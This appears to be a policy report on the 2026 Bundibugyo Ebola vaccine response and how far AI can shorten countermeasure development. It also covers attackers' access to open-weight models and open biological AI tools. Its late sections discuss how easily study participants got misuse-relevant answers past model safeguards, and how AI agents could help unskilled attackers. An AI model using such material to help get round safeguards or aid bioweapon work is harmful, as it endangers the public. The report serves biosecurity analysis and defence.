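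Oxford's partner, the Serum Institute of India, made enough drug substance (a vaccine's active ingredient, before it is turned into finished doses) for the first trials in 14 days. The 14 days started only when the essential materials arrived, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). The institute could work so fast because the vaccine uses the same viral vector as the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, so the institute already had a production line. The year before, it had made a Rift Valley fever vaccine in 16 days.

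Oxford vaccinated its first volunteer on 24 July, according to the University of Oxford's *EBOLA* (2026). This was day 68, and 80 days after WHO received the alert. Manufacturing the drug substance took less than a fifth of those 80 days. The trial was for 50 healthy adults, and the Oxford Vaccine Group vaccinated a small sentinel group first to check for harmful reactions. Moderna gave its first doses in Canada in early August. During the West African epidemic, getting from the first reported case to a Phase 1 trial took more than twice as long, even though Zaire vaccines were already in early development.

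The speed of vaccine development depended heavily on the platform. In the first weeks, WHO's advisers prioritised two vaccines, Oxford's and IAVI's. IAVI's uses the same kind of viral vector as Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the Zaire species. But CEPI did not announce a manufacturing partner for the IAVI vaccine's trial doses until 30 July, and the vaccine had not entered a trial by day 100. CEPI acknowledges that only some platforms are ready for a response this rapid.

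By day 75, a week after the first injection, the Serum Institute had stockpiled about 620,000 doses, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026). This was large-scale at-risk manufacturing, because nobody knew whether the vaccine protected people. The vaccine stayed out of an efficacy trial for the next four months, but not because of a dose shortage.

### The slow steps

At day 100, researchers were still writing the protocol for an efficacy trial called Tumaini and assembling the group to run it. The trial can test several vaccines under one set of rules. It uses ring vaccination, which means offering a vaccine to the contacts of each confirmed patient. These contacts are the people most likely to fall ill, so the trial needs fewer volunteers than one that recruits from the general population.

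The Tumaini trial began on 23 October, day 159, with Ervebo. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) dates the first vaccination to 26 October, but Epicentre, the research arm of Médecins Sans Frontières, published it on 23 October. EconoTimes' *DR Congo Opens Tumaini Trial to Test Ebola Vaccines Against Bundibugyo* (2026) reports that WHO's director-general said on the 23rd that participants had received the vaccine, so the later date is almost certainly a mistake. Only four people had received Ervebo by 27 October, according to EconoTimes' *Four Participants Vaccinated in DRC Trial Testing Ervebo Against Bundibugyo* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that the trial measures severe illness or death, not infection. Even a good result might therefore not show how much vaccination slows the spread.

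Oxford's vaccine, the first designed for Bundibugyo, entered the Tumaini trial on 30 November, day 197. WHO's advisers had recommended it and Moderna's vaccine on 4 November, after reviewing the animal and Phase 1 data. Oxford's first trial participant in Bunia came 129 days after its first volunteer, with 103 of those days before the recommendation and 26 after it. Moderna's doses had reached the country by the end of November but were not yet in the trial, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

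The epidemic more than doubled in size between day 100 and early December:

| Date in 2026 | Day | Stage of the vaccine response | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 101 | Efficacy trial in preparation | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 13 September | 119 | Efficacy trial in preparation | Over 7,200 | Over 3,500 |
| 20 October | 156 | Three days before Tumaini began with Ervebo | 9,704 | 4,687 |
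| 29 November | 196 | One day before Oxford's vaccine joined | 12,366 | 6,082 |
| 2 December | 199 | Ervebo and Oxford's vaccine in the trial | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The August and December figures are from WHO updates published in those months, both titled *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*. The September figures are CEPI's. The other two rows are government counts reported in Xinhua's *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues* (2026) and *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). CEPI gave slightly lower totals for 30 November, over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, probably because the dashboard it used was a few days behind.

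Confirmed cases rose by about 71 a day between late August and 20 October, and by about 66 a day from then until 2 December. The epidemic was large but not accelerating, at least among confirmed cases. Tumaini had barely begun, so vaccines can't explain the lack of acceleration. Other control measures may have helped, or testing may have missed a growing share of cases.

More than half of the confirmed cases up to 2 December came after day 100, so a working vaccine that reached people soon after then could have prevented many of them. But meeting the target would not have helped the first 5,800 or so patients. Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, acknowledged in August that even on the fastest timelines, new vaccines would not arrive in time for the earliest phase of the outbreak (*New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses*, 2026).

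The Ebola vaccine effort began human testing faster than the COVID-19 effort had, but it had lost that lead by the start of its efficacy trial. Oxford's first volunteer received the Bundibugyo vaccine 70 days after a laboratory confirmed the outbreak, whereas Pfizer and BioNTech took 103 days from the publication of the coronavirus sequence to dose their first volunteer. Oxford's vaccine reached an efficacy trial after 199 days, compared with 198 for Pfizer-BioNTech's.

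The comparison with West Africa is more favourable, but it depends on when the count starts. IPPS notes that vaccine efficacy trials there began about six months after the emergency declaration. In 2026, Ervebo reached that stage a little over five months after the declaration, and Oxford's vaccine about six and a half months after. Counted from the first report to WHO, trials took more than ten months to begin in West Africa and less than seven for Oxford's vaccine. Much of that improvement came from declaring the emergency sooner after the first report.

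### Why the efficacy trial took so long

The outbreak showed how much time can pass even when a vaccine already exists. The Ervebo vaccine was licensed for the Zaire species and had an international stockpile, so nobody had to design it or set up production. But nobody knew whether it worked against Bundibugyo. In May, WHO's vaccine experts advised against using it outside controlled research. On 31 July, after new data pointed to possible cross-protection, another WHO advisory group recommended a Phase 3 trial. Ervebo's stockpile managers released 70,000 doses, 20,000 for the trial and 50,000 for health and other frontline workers. The first trial participant received a dose 84 days after the recommendation.

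Researchers could have answered some questions about Ervebo before the outbreak. On 25 August, CEPI announced $4.17 million for four studies of blood from thousands of people who had already received Zaire vaccines, to see whether their antibodies also recognise Bundibugyo. Scientists could have tested many of these samples years earlier. Antibody results alone would not have proved that Ervebo protects people against Bundibugyo, but they might have led to an earlier decision about a trial.

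Missing data also held back the new vaccines. According to Gavi, no Bundibugyo vaccines were at an advanced stage before the outbreak, and CEPI found no substantial earlier data on the virus from its rapid-response platforms. CEPI also says that scientists still can't measure an immune response quickly, which is a serious problem because the 100-day plan relies on immune responses for the first authorisation. The first injection of Oxford's vaccine was on day 68, instead of about day 30 as in the plan.

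Laboratories had some of what they needed but couldn't always use it promptly. The Uganda Virus Research Institute already had test methods, reagents and blood samples from survivors of earlier outbreaks, which it adapted for Bundibugyo. One of its researchers said that without them the team would have been "just observing". But elsewhere in the same laboratory network, organisations had to arrange transport and negotiate cross-border agreements before they could share samples. CEPI wants these agreements signed before the next outbreak. The terms need care because the samples may contain a dangerous virus, but much of the negotiation can be done without knowing which outbreak comes next.

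Preparing trials in advance helped drug trials start much sooner. PARTNERS, a trial of treatments for people with the disease, enrolled its first patient on 2 July, day 46. Researchers had finished its core protocol at a workshop in Kampala in February 2024 and used it in Rwanda's Marburg outbreak that year, so they only needed to add sections for the new countries and virus. The trial tests an antibody treatment called MBP134 and the antiviral remdesivir, separately and together, against supportive care alone. It had 200 participants within 14 weeks of the outbreak's declaration. A second trial, of a pill for people exposed to the virus, enrolled its first participant on 16 July. Earlier safety tests of MBP134 and remdesivir in people also helped, but such testing does not seem to fully explain the earlier start, because Ervebo had also been through safety tests in people and its trial began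 almost four months after PARTNERS.

Money was a further constraint. In August CEPI was seeking $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule, in addition to contributions such as the $50 million the US State Department had committed in June. It warned that late-stage trials would be delayed without the money. The wider African response plan aimed to raise $518 million, of which $333.2 million had been disbursed by late August. CEPI did not estimate how many days of delay the shortage had caused, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the other causes.

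From the beginning, fighting in Ituri restricted the movement of surveillance teams and the transport of samples, and some contacts of patients fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them. Ring vaccination depends on finding contacts, so difficulty reaching them threatens both the efficacy trial and any later vaccination campaign. In the eight weeks to early December, health workers followed up 79–84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%. WHO attributes the shortfall to insecurity, poor transport and phone coverage, fear, and displacement, among other causes. In August, Lurie and Kelland judged that surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support any effective vaccine rollout.

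Uganda's health service could find and isolate patients, and it controlled the virus without a vaccine. It also screened people at the border and quarantined contacts. The virus reached Uganda in May, but the country detected no new cases after 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). That was eight days before anyone received a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo. Uganda faced far fewer cases and no comparable conflict, so the same methods might not have been enough in Ituri.

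### The missing evidence on AI

OpenAI announced CEPI's access to GPT-Rosalind on 29 May, 12 days after the emergency declaration. R&D World reported that CEPI was applying the model to this outbreak, but by early December there appeared to be no public evidence that GPT-Rosalind or any other AI model had contributed to a Bundibugyo vaccine, drug or test.

CEPI's review of the first 100 days and Lurie and Kelland's account don't mention AI. They attribute the speed to existing platforms and partnerships, and to earlier research on related viruses. CEPI's staff or partners may have used AI for literature searches or paperwork without reporting it, so we can't conclude that it made no difference. But CEPI had a strong reason to publicise any large time saving, because it is planning its own AI platform and was appealing for money.

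GPT-Rosalind probably arrived too late to influence the design of the leading vaccines. Scientists already had antigen designs from work on related viruses when the outbreak began, and CEPI announced funding for its first three candidates on 1 June, three days after OpenAI's announcement. AI may have had more room to help with later tasks, such as analysing trial data or preparing regulatory documents.

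### A natural virus in a conflict zone

Bundibugyo is easier to contain than some of the threats defenders must prepare for. It spreads through direct contact with body fluids, and people usually can't pass it on until they have symptoms, so health workers have a chance to find contacts before they infect others. An airborne virus that spread before people felt ill would leave much less time. A deliberate attack could also begin in several places at once, whereas this outbreak seems to have started in one mining area.

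The conflict, on the other hand, may have slowed the response. In a peaceful country with good laboratories, doctors might have identified the virus earlier and researchers might have opened a trial sooner. The 197 days it took to reach the first efficacy test of a matched vaccine in this difficult outbreak are therefore not a minimum for future ones.

The early speed may be hard to repeat with a less familiar virus. Bundibugyo is rare, but scientists had spent more than a decade developing vaccines for its relatives, the Zaire and Sudan ebolaviruses and Marburg virus. They had survivor samples, early vaccine constructs and two platforms ready to use. For a virus from a neglected family, developers might need much longer than 80 days to give a first human dose.

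The outbreak also can't show how much a head start helps defenders, because it involved no attacker and CEPI had no reported access to GPT-Rosalind before it began. OpenAI announced CEPI's access 35 days after the first known patient fell ill. To learn whether early access helps, researchers would need an outbreak in which defenders had used such tools beforehand to prepare vaccines, tests or trial plans.

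## Which steps of countermeasure development can AI shorten?

Moderna spent two days designing its COVID-19 vaccine, 0.6% of the 342 days it took to reach authorisation. If a step takes a fraction p of a project's time and AI makes that step s times faster, the project's length falls by a fraction p × (1 − 1/s), which can't exceed p. Trials took 200 of Pfizer-BioNTech's 326 days, or 61%, so cutting a quarter off the trials would have saved 50 days. Even in the 100-day plan, which compresses every other step, the two days for adapting a prototype are only 2% of the total. To make much difference to response time, AI has to speed up the later steps or reduce the number of candidates that fail in them.

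AI could save far more than two days for a developer facing a virus with no well-studied relative. The MERS research that let Moderna design its vaccine so quickly had taken years, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Scientists published the structure of the new coronavirus's spike, the protein the vaccine targets, on 15 February 2020, about five weeks after its sequence. AI tools can now predict such a structure in hours, though this would not have helped Moderna much, since it had fixed its design a month before the structure came out.

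Restrictions on AI can also delay work by more time than the AI saves. The National Academies describe vaccine researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, to develop an mpox vaccine. The model's developers had planned to block work on certain viral sequences, and the researchers waited several weeks for permission.

### AI-designed vaccines and proteins

In June 2026, researchers led by the University of Cambridge published results from the first human trial of a vaccine whose antigen was designed entirely by computer. They had used machine learning to combine features shared by the sarbecoviruses, the group of coronaviruses that includes the causes of SARS and COVID-19. In the trial, 39 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 50 received the vaccine as DNA through a needle-free jet. The researchers found no significant side effects, and the volunteers' immune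 systems responded to human viruses and to related bat viruses.

The trial did not test whether the vaccine prevents infection. In Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained*, Neil Mabbott, an immunologist at the University of Edinburgh, called the immune responses "modest" and said it was uncertain how long protection would last. The volunteers were already immunised against COVID-19 and the trial was not randomised, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*. That makes it hard to tell how much of the response was new and how much was a boost to existing immunity.

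Designing an antigen to work against many viruses may also weaken the response to a particular one. In guinea pigs, a computer-designed sarbecovirus antigen produced more antibodies against the original SARS virus than an antigen taken from the COVID-19 virus did. After three doses, however, the COVID-19 antigen produced the stronger response to the COVID-19 virus (*A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2*).

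The Cambridge vaccine took a long time to get through a small trial. ISRCTN's *pEVAC-PS Vaccine Study Protocol* (2021) is dated 17 September 2021, almost five years before the results came out. Developers ran first trials in a few months during the pandemic, so most of the delay was probably the ordinary pace of research without an emergency, which a faster design tool would not have changed.

Another computer-designed product, the COVID-19 vaccine SKYCovione, has got much further. It is built on a nanoparticle from the University of Washington and was the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a Phase 3 trial. It received emergency approval during the pandemic. Designed proteins can therefore become approved vaccines, but SKYCovione still needed large trials.

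OpenAI's protein-design results from November 2026 concern a much earlier step. GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, very small proteins meant to bind a chosen spot on a target. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) names the five targets, all of which are human proteins, not viral ones. Of the 35 hits, 18 were for a single target, IL-17A, and just one was for TrkA, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

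GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and choose which candidates to test, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, an AI tool for designing proteins, reported a hit rate of 19%, though the two teams ran different experiments. OpenAI's models did better when they redesigned the binding loops of working nanobodies, which are small antibodies. Of the 182 redesigned sequences, 128 (70%) bound.

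A hit rate of 11% is useful because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs and keep the ones that work. But binding is only the first requirement. To treat an infection, a protein would have to bind to a part the virus needs, tightly enough to stop the virus. It would also have to survive in the body, reach the infected tissue, and avoid binding to human proteins or provoking an immune reaction. OpenAI's tests covered none of these additional requirements. A vaccine is even further off, because its antigen has to make a person's immune system produce the protection, and these experiments did not involve an immune system.

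Protein design could speed up the development of antibody treatments. Developers have usually had to find a recovered patient and isolate antibodies from that person's immune cells. The National Academies expect better design tools to let developers start from the viral sequence instead. This could plausibly save weeks at the start of an outbreak, but the antibody would still need the usual safety and efficacy trials.

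### Where AI could save more than design time

The later steps offer larger savings, but the evidence for them is thinner. The table compares them with the 326-day Pfizer-BioNTech timeline.

| Step | Time at stake | Evidence that AI saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing candidates less likely to fail | Months or years per failure | Fewer early failures among drugs, but no measured saving in days |
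| Predicting protection from immune markers | 105 days, the whole efficacy trial | Plausible |
| Trial design and site selection | Part of 200 days | Plausible |
| Manufacturing process development | Part of the 103 days before the first volunteer | Measured cost saving in one experiment; a time saving is plausible |
| Regulatory paperwork | 23 days | Plausible, but small in an emergency |

### Choosing candidates that are less likely to fail

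The best data on failures come from drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a review of the pipelines of AI-focused biotechnology companies, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, where ProMarket puts the historical average at about half. About 40% succeeded in Phase 2, in line with the industry's historical average. AI seems good at finding molecules that people can safely take, but so far it is no better than older methods at finding ones that work.

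A newer comparison supports the same conclusion. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small companies' AI-enabled programmes with other programmes at similar companies. The AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase 1 and did about as well as the others in Phase 2. There were too few Phase 3 results to analyse. Roland reasonably argues that if AI were only pushing weak candidates through Phase 1, more of them should have failed in Phase 2, and they did not. However, the sample was small, and industry-wide success rates had not changed.

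If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate from 50% to 85% and the Phase 2 rate stayed at 40%, a candidate's chance of passing both phases would rise from 20% to 34%. A developer would then need about three candidates, instead of five, for each one that reached Phase 3. A company that tests its candidates one after another could save years. During a pandemic, many developers test candidates at the same time, so higher success rates make it more likely that one of them works but don't necessarily make the first success come sooner. The gain may also be smaller for vaccines on an established platform, because developers already know a lot about the platform's safety.

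Researchers also hope to drop bad vaccine candidates sooner. *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, calls this failing faster. Bringing a new vaccine to the US market costs $886.8 million on average, so a developer that wasted less on each one could prepare vaccines against more viruses with the same budget. That would be valuable even if no single vaccine arrived earlier.

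AI sped up the discovery of rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, but its trials are still the usual length. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. Across its programmes, the company takes an average of 12 to 18 months to nominate a candidate for preclinical testing, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. If these figures are right, AI saves at least a year per drug.

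In a Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. Insilico Medicine then planned a Phase 3 trial in which 320 patients would take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. This last stage could therefore take longer than an ordinary discovery phase.

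Rentosertib is a poor guide to how long an outbreak vaccine would take, because it is meant to treat lung scarring, which develops slowly, and regulators are under no pressure to approve such a treatment within months. It is a better guide to antiviral drugs, because discovering them can take years and AI could therefore save more time. But developers would have to do most of the discovery work before an outbreak for the drugs to help during it.

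### Predicting protection from immune markers

An agreed correlate of protection could have replaced the efficacy trial in the Pfizer-BioNTech timeline and saved up to 105 days, more than fifty times what instant design would have saved Moderna. Machine learning is well suited to finding such correlates. CIDRAP describes researchers using it to look for patterns in measurements such as where antibodies bind, in datasets too complex for people to search unaided.

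The obstacle is a lack of data. To learn which immune responses protect people, a model needs records of which vaccinated people later fell ill and which didn't. For a new virus, no such records exist until after an efficacy trial or something like one. A model could use data from related viruses, but someone would still have to check that the same immune marker predicts protection against the new one. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's latest report lists no newly agreed markers, which suggests that better pattern-finding has not yet solved this problem.

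Even with a perfect marker, researchers must wait for immunity to form. *Low-dose mRNA-1273 COVID-19 vaccine generates durable memory enhanced by cross-reactive T cells* reports that researchers in Moderna's Phase 1 trial took blood on about day 43 to measure the response to both doses. A one-dose vaccine, which AI might help to design, would cut this wait to about two weeks.

### Trial design and site selection

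AI could plausibly help with efficacy trials by predicting where an outbreak will spread, finding eligible volunteers or simulating different trial designs. If a forecast led researchers to places where infections were twice as common, they would wait half as long for enough cases. AstraZeneca chose trial sites in South Africa and Brazil on the same principle, without AI. Insilico Medicine uses its own software to predict and improve trial outcomes, but its announcement includes no figure for time saved.

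Across the industry, development times grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade. Roland names slow enrolment and longer gaps between trials as major causes. More companies were using AI in the same period, so any time AI saved was too little to offset the delays. This comparison can't show how long development would have taken without AI.

In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the drug trial PARTNERS started early because researchers had agreed on its core protocol two years before. A language model can draft a protocol in minutes, but health ministries, ethics committees and hospitals in several countries take much longer to agree on it. AI can speed up that agreement only indirectly, for example by translating documents or preparing answers to reviewers' questions.

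### Manufacturing and paperwork

Process development means finding the ingredients and conditions that reliably produce a lot of a product. It takes many rounds of trial and error, which makes it a good task for an automated laboratory. In the experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks that cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, GPT-5 proposed reaction mixtures, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that repeated experiments are the bottleneck in much of biology and that automated laboratories can remove it. Only two of the model's 480 plate designs had fundamental flaws, according to The Decoder.

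Ginkgo and OpenAI measured a lower cost but did not measure a shorter schedule, and they used one easily made protein in one cell-free system. Vaccine manufacturers also have to show that every batch is pure, sterile and consistent. Some of those tests take a fixed time, such as checking whether microbes grow in a sample. On a familiar platform, there may be little time left to save. For example, the Serum Institute of India used an existing process to make the active ingredient for Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine in 14 days. AI-run laboratories could help more with new products that have no existing process, including designed proteins.

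Language models can most obviously help with paperwork, and regulators are preparing for this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued draft guidance on companies' use of AI in their submissions, and Japan's regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer, according to Roland. Neither measure comes with an estimate of time saved. AI could save substantial time on vaccines that developers prepare between outbreaks, when filing and review take about a year, but it can't save more than a few weeks in an emergency.

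### Smaller trials and vaccines made in advance

The optimists' best argument is that AI could help design more effective vaccines, rather than design them faster. A more effective vaccine needs a smaller trial because the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people shows up sooner. Suppose a developer has to show that its vaccine prevents more than 30% of cases and wants a 90% chance of succeeding. By a standard statistical approximation, the trial needs about 150 cases of the disease if the vaccine really prevents 60% of cases, but only about 35 if it prevents 80%. Better antigens could therefore cut the wait for infections by around three-quarters.

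That would be a large saving for a disease whose vaccine would otherwise be mediocre. It would have made little difference to the first COVID-19 vaccines, since Moderna's already prevented 94% of cases. A developer also can't count on it, because only the trial shows how effective the vaccine is.

The need to check safety also limits how small or short a trial can be. About 15,000 people received Moderna's vaccine in its Phase 3 trial. If a side effect occurs in one person in 100,000, there is only a 14% chance that even one person in a group that size will have it, and the chance is lower in a smaller trial. Some side effects take weeks to appear. The FDA asked developers of COVID-19 vaccines for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. With 28 days between doses, that comes to about three months from the first injection, however good the antigen is. AI can help researchers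 spot a pattern in safety reports sooner, but only after people have had the side effect.

Jonathan Heeney, the Cambridge scientist behind the sarbecovirus vaccine, wants to do the slow work before an outbreak. In Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?*, Heeney describes antigens that represent a range of possible variants, including ones that may cause future outbreaks. AI can search millions of combinations, and the team then makes the best 10 to 20 antigens and tests them in the laboratory. The antigens work with different vaccine platforms, and Heeney's group chose a sturdy poxvirus vector for its vaccine against several haemorrhagic fevers because parts of Africa lack reliable cold storage.

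If a suitable vaccine had finished its early trials before the COVID-19 pandemic, developers could have skipped 198 of Pfizer-BioNTech's 326 days. If regulators had also accepted immune responses as evidence, developers could have skipped another 105. Saul Faust, who led the sarbecovirus trial, argues that advancing such vaccines before an outbreak could save millions of lives. Lbachir BenMohamed of the University of California, Irvine, who used AI to develop a different broad coronavirus vaccine, told CIDRAP that the wait for a vaccine in a new coronavirus pandemic could be much shorter.

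I find this more convincing than any claim about designing vaccines in days, but the evidence is still early.

Researchers can't run an efficacy trial against a virus that does not exist yet, so they can only check whether antibodies recognise its known relatives. The sarbecovirus vaccine still needs a Phase 2 trial, and it would not work against a virus from another family. Having an existing vaccine doesn't guarantee that a trial will start quickly either, as the wait for Ervebo's trial against Bundibugyo showed.

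### Challenge trials and platform-based approval

Regulators and researchers could save much of the same time without AI. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate some volunteers and then deliberately expose all of them to the pathogen under medical supervision, so nobody has to wait for natural infections. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers became infected and the vaccine prevented 80% of infections, about 25 people in each group would usually be enough to show that it worked, whereas Moderna's efficacy trial needed more than 30,000 people in total.

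Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, are too dangerous for many of the worst diseases. About half of the confirmed patients in the Bundibugyo outbreak died, so no ethics committee is likely to approve a challenge trial with that virus. Researchers can justify a trial more easily when the disease is mild in young adults or doctors have a reliable treatment, but early in a pandemic they may not know whether either is true. Healthy young volunteers also may not respond to a vaccine as older people do. The trials take time to prepare as well, and British researchers began the first COVID-19 challenge study in early 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. Agreeing on the rules and preparing the facilities beforehand could make such trials useful sooner.

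Platform-based approval would let regulators rely on what they already know about a vaccine technology when a developer inserts a new target. Regulators do something similar with seasonal flu vaccines, which manufacturers update without a new efficacy trial each time. This works partly because scientists have decades of experience with flu antibodies. For a virus from an unfamiliar family, data from the same platform can support the choice of dose and reduce the need for some safety tests, but they can't show that the new target produces protection.

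Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine uses the same vector as a COVID-19 vaccine that millions of people have received. If WHO's advisers had agreed beforehand how much of the COVID-19 vaccine's safety record would count, they might have needed less new data and recommended the efficacy trial sooner. Researchers would still have needed the trial in Bunia to find out whether the vaccine prevents the disease.

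## How soon could an attacker use the same tools?

An attacker's timeline is the wait until an AI capability spreads beyond vetted users, plus the preparation time between getting that capability and being able to cause an outbreak. The wait is the defenders' head start. For general language models, it is probably four to ten months. For many biological AI tools, it is zero because their developers published them openly. Preparation time is much harder to estimate. It seems long for most people, but there is little evidence about trained biologists, who could probably prepare faster than anyone else outside a government.

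### How far open models trail closed ones

Vetted users lose their advantage when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run a copy. Users can remove the safeguards from their copies, and the developer can't monitor or recall those copies. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period before a new capability spreads this widely an "adaptation buffer".

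Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the lag with an index that combines many AI tests into one score. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi and scored 158.2. The scores are uncertain, and the likely ranges for Kimi and GPT-5.5 overlap, so a lag calculated from one pair of models could easily be wrong by months.

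Estimates of the lag also vary with the subject and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and six to seven months for cybersecurity alone in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, even unintentionally, so the longer figure may be closer to the real gap.

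There appears to be no equivalent published estimate for biology, so a lag of four to ten months is only a reasonable guess. The lag could be longer if open-weight developers leave sensitive biological data out of training, or shorter if the relevant knowledge comes mostly from scientific papers that every developer can use.

Defenders get the full benefit of the lag only if they receive a model as soon as its closed version comes out. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 but didn't release the version for vetted biologists until June, so defenders lost at least five weeks of their head start. A company could lengthen the head start by giving defenders a model before its public release.

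The lag also depends on whether the safeguards on public models work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards. This figure is self-reported and concerns models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't measure how well current safeguards work. But if they work no better, the head start from a restricted general model could also be close to zero.

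### Biological tools that anyone can download

In 2025 the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of biological AI tools and their potential for misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that they found 1,107 tools from 76 countries, while *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a January 2026 presentation (Zakaria, 2026), gives the total as 1,131. Developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

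The researchers then chose 57 of the most advanced tools and assessed what each could do and how easily people could get it. They rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing a closer look), according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Forty-seven of the 57 tools were at least partly open source, and eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report that the researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its openness, so developers do not seem to have held back the riskier ones.

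When a developer publishes a tool openly from the start, attackers can download it on the same day as defenders, so defenders get no head start. Nobody can create one later because, as Zakaria notes, developers can't recall a tool once it is out. A public-health laboratory that needs approval for new software may even start later than an individual who doesn't. CEPI's planned tiers of access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine can protect data and tools that CEPI controls, but not open tools that users can already get elsewhere.

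Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains why so many of these tools are open. Biologists have a strong tradition of sharing their methods, and research groups in many countries can build a leading tool fairly cheaply. A few large technology companies might agree to restrict their chatbots, but hundreds of university laboratories are much less likely to do the same. If one country imposed strict rules, some developers could move elsewhere.

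Few developers of biological AI tools add their own safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools, which found that only 3% had any. In July 2026 the United States still had no federal requirement that AI developers evaluate biological risk before a public release, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). Some developers do restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, offers its protein-design system AlphaProteo only to selected researchers. Defenders can therefore get a head start with a biological tool, but only if its developer decides to give them one before releasing it.

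An attacker who can download a biological tool may still be unable to use it. Around 2024, Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use such tools successfully, because they would need scientific knowledge and programming skills. AI agents are lowering that barrier. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites evaluations in which agents could already choose and run several of these tools, at least for initial tasks. An unskilled attacker may therefore have to wait until an open-weight agent can operate the tool for them, even if the tool has been public for years.

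### What slowed Aum Shinrikyo

An attacker who has a design on a computer must still turn it into a living agent before it can infect anyone, so misuse may take longer than much of the worry about AI and biology assumes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of steps that runs from a harmful intention, through an idea and biological data, to a living agent that someone has to grow, test and release. An attacker has to complete every step without being caught, and usually without help from outside experts.

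The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money and thousands of members, some with scientific training. Over about five years it made several attempts to spread disease, none of which is known to have killed anyone. The group had trouble both producing the agents and spreading them. Secrecy made these problems worse, because members could not ask outside specialists what they were doing wrong. In March 1995 the cult instead used a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Police raids then ended its weapons work.

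Aum's failures are strong evidence that money, determination and some scientific training are not enough for a quick attack. They are less reassuring about the future. The Japanese authorities did not stop the biological work for years, so the cult had time to fail and try again. An AI model could now give a secretive group some of the technical advice that Aum could not safely seek from outsiders. It would help less with obtaining materials or with skills that people learn mainly by doing.

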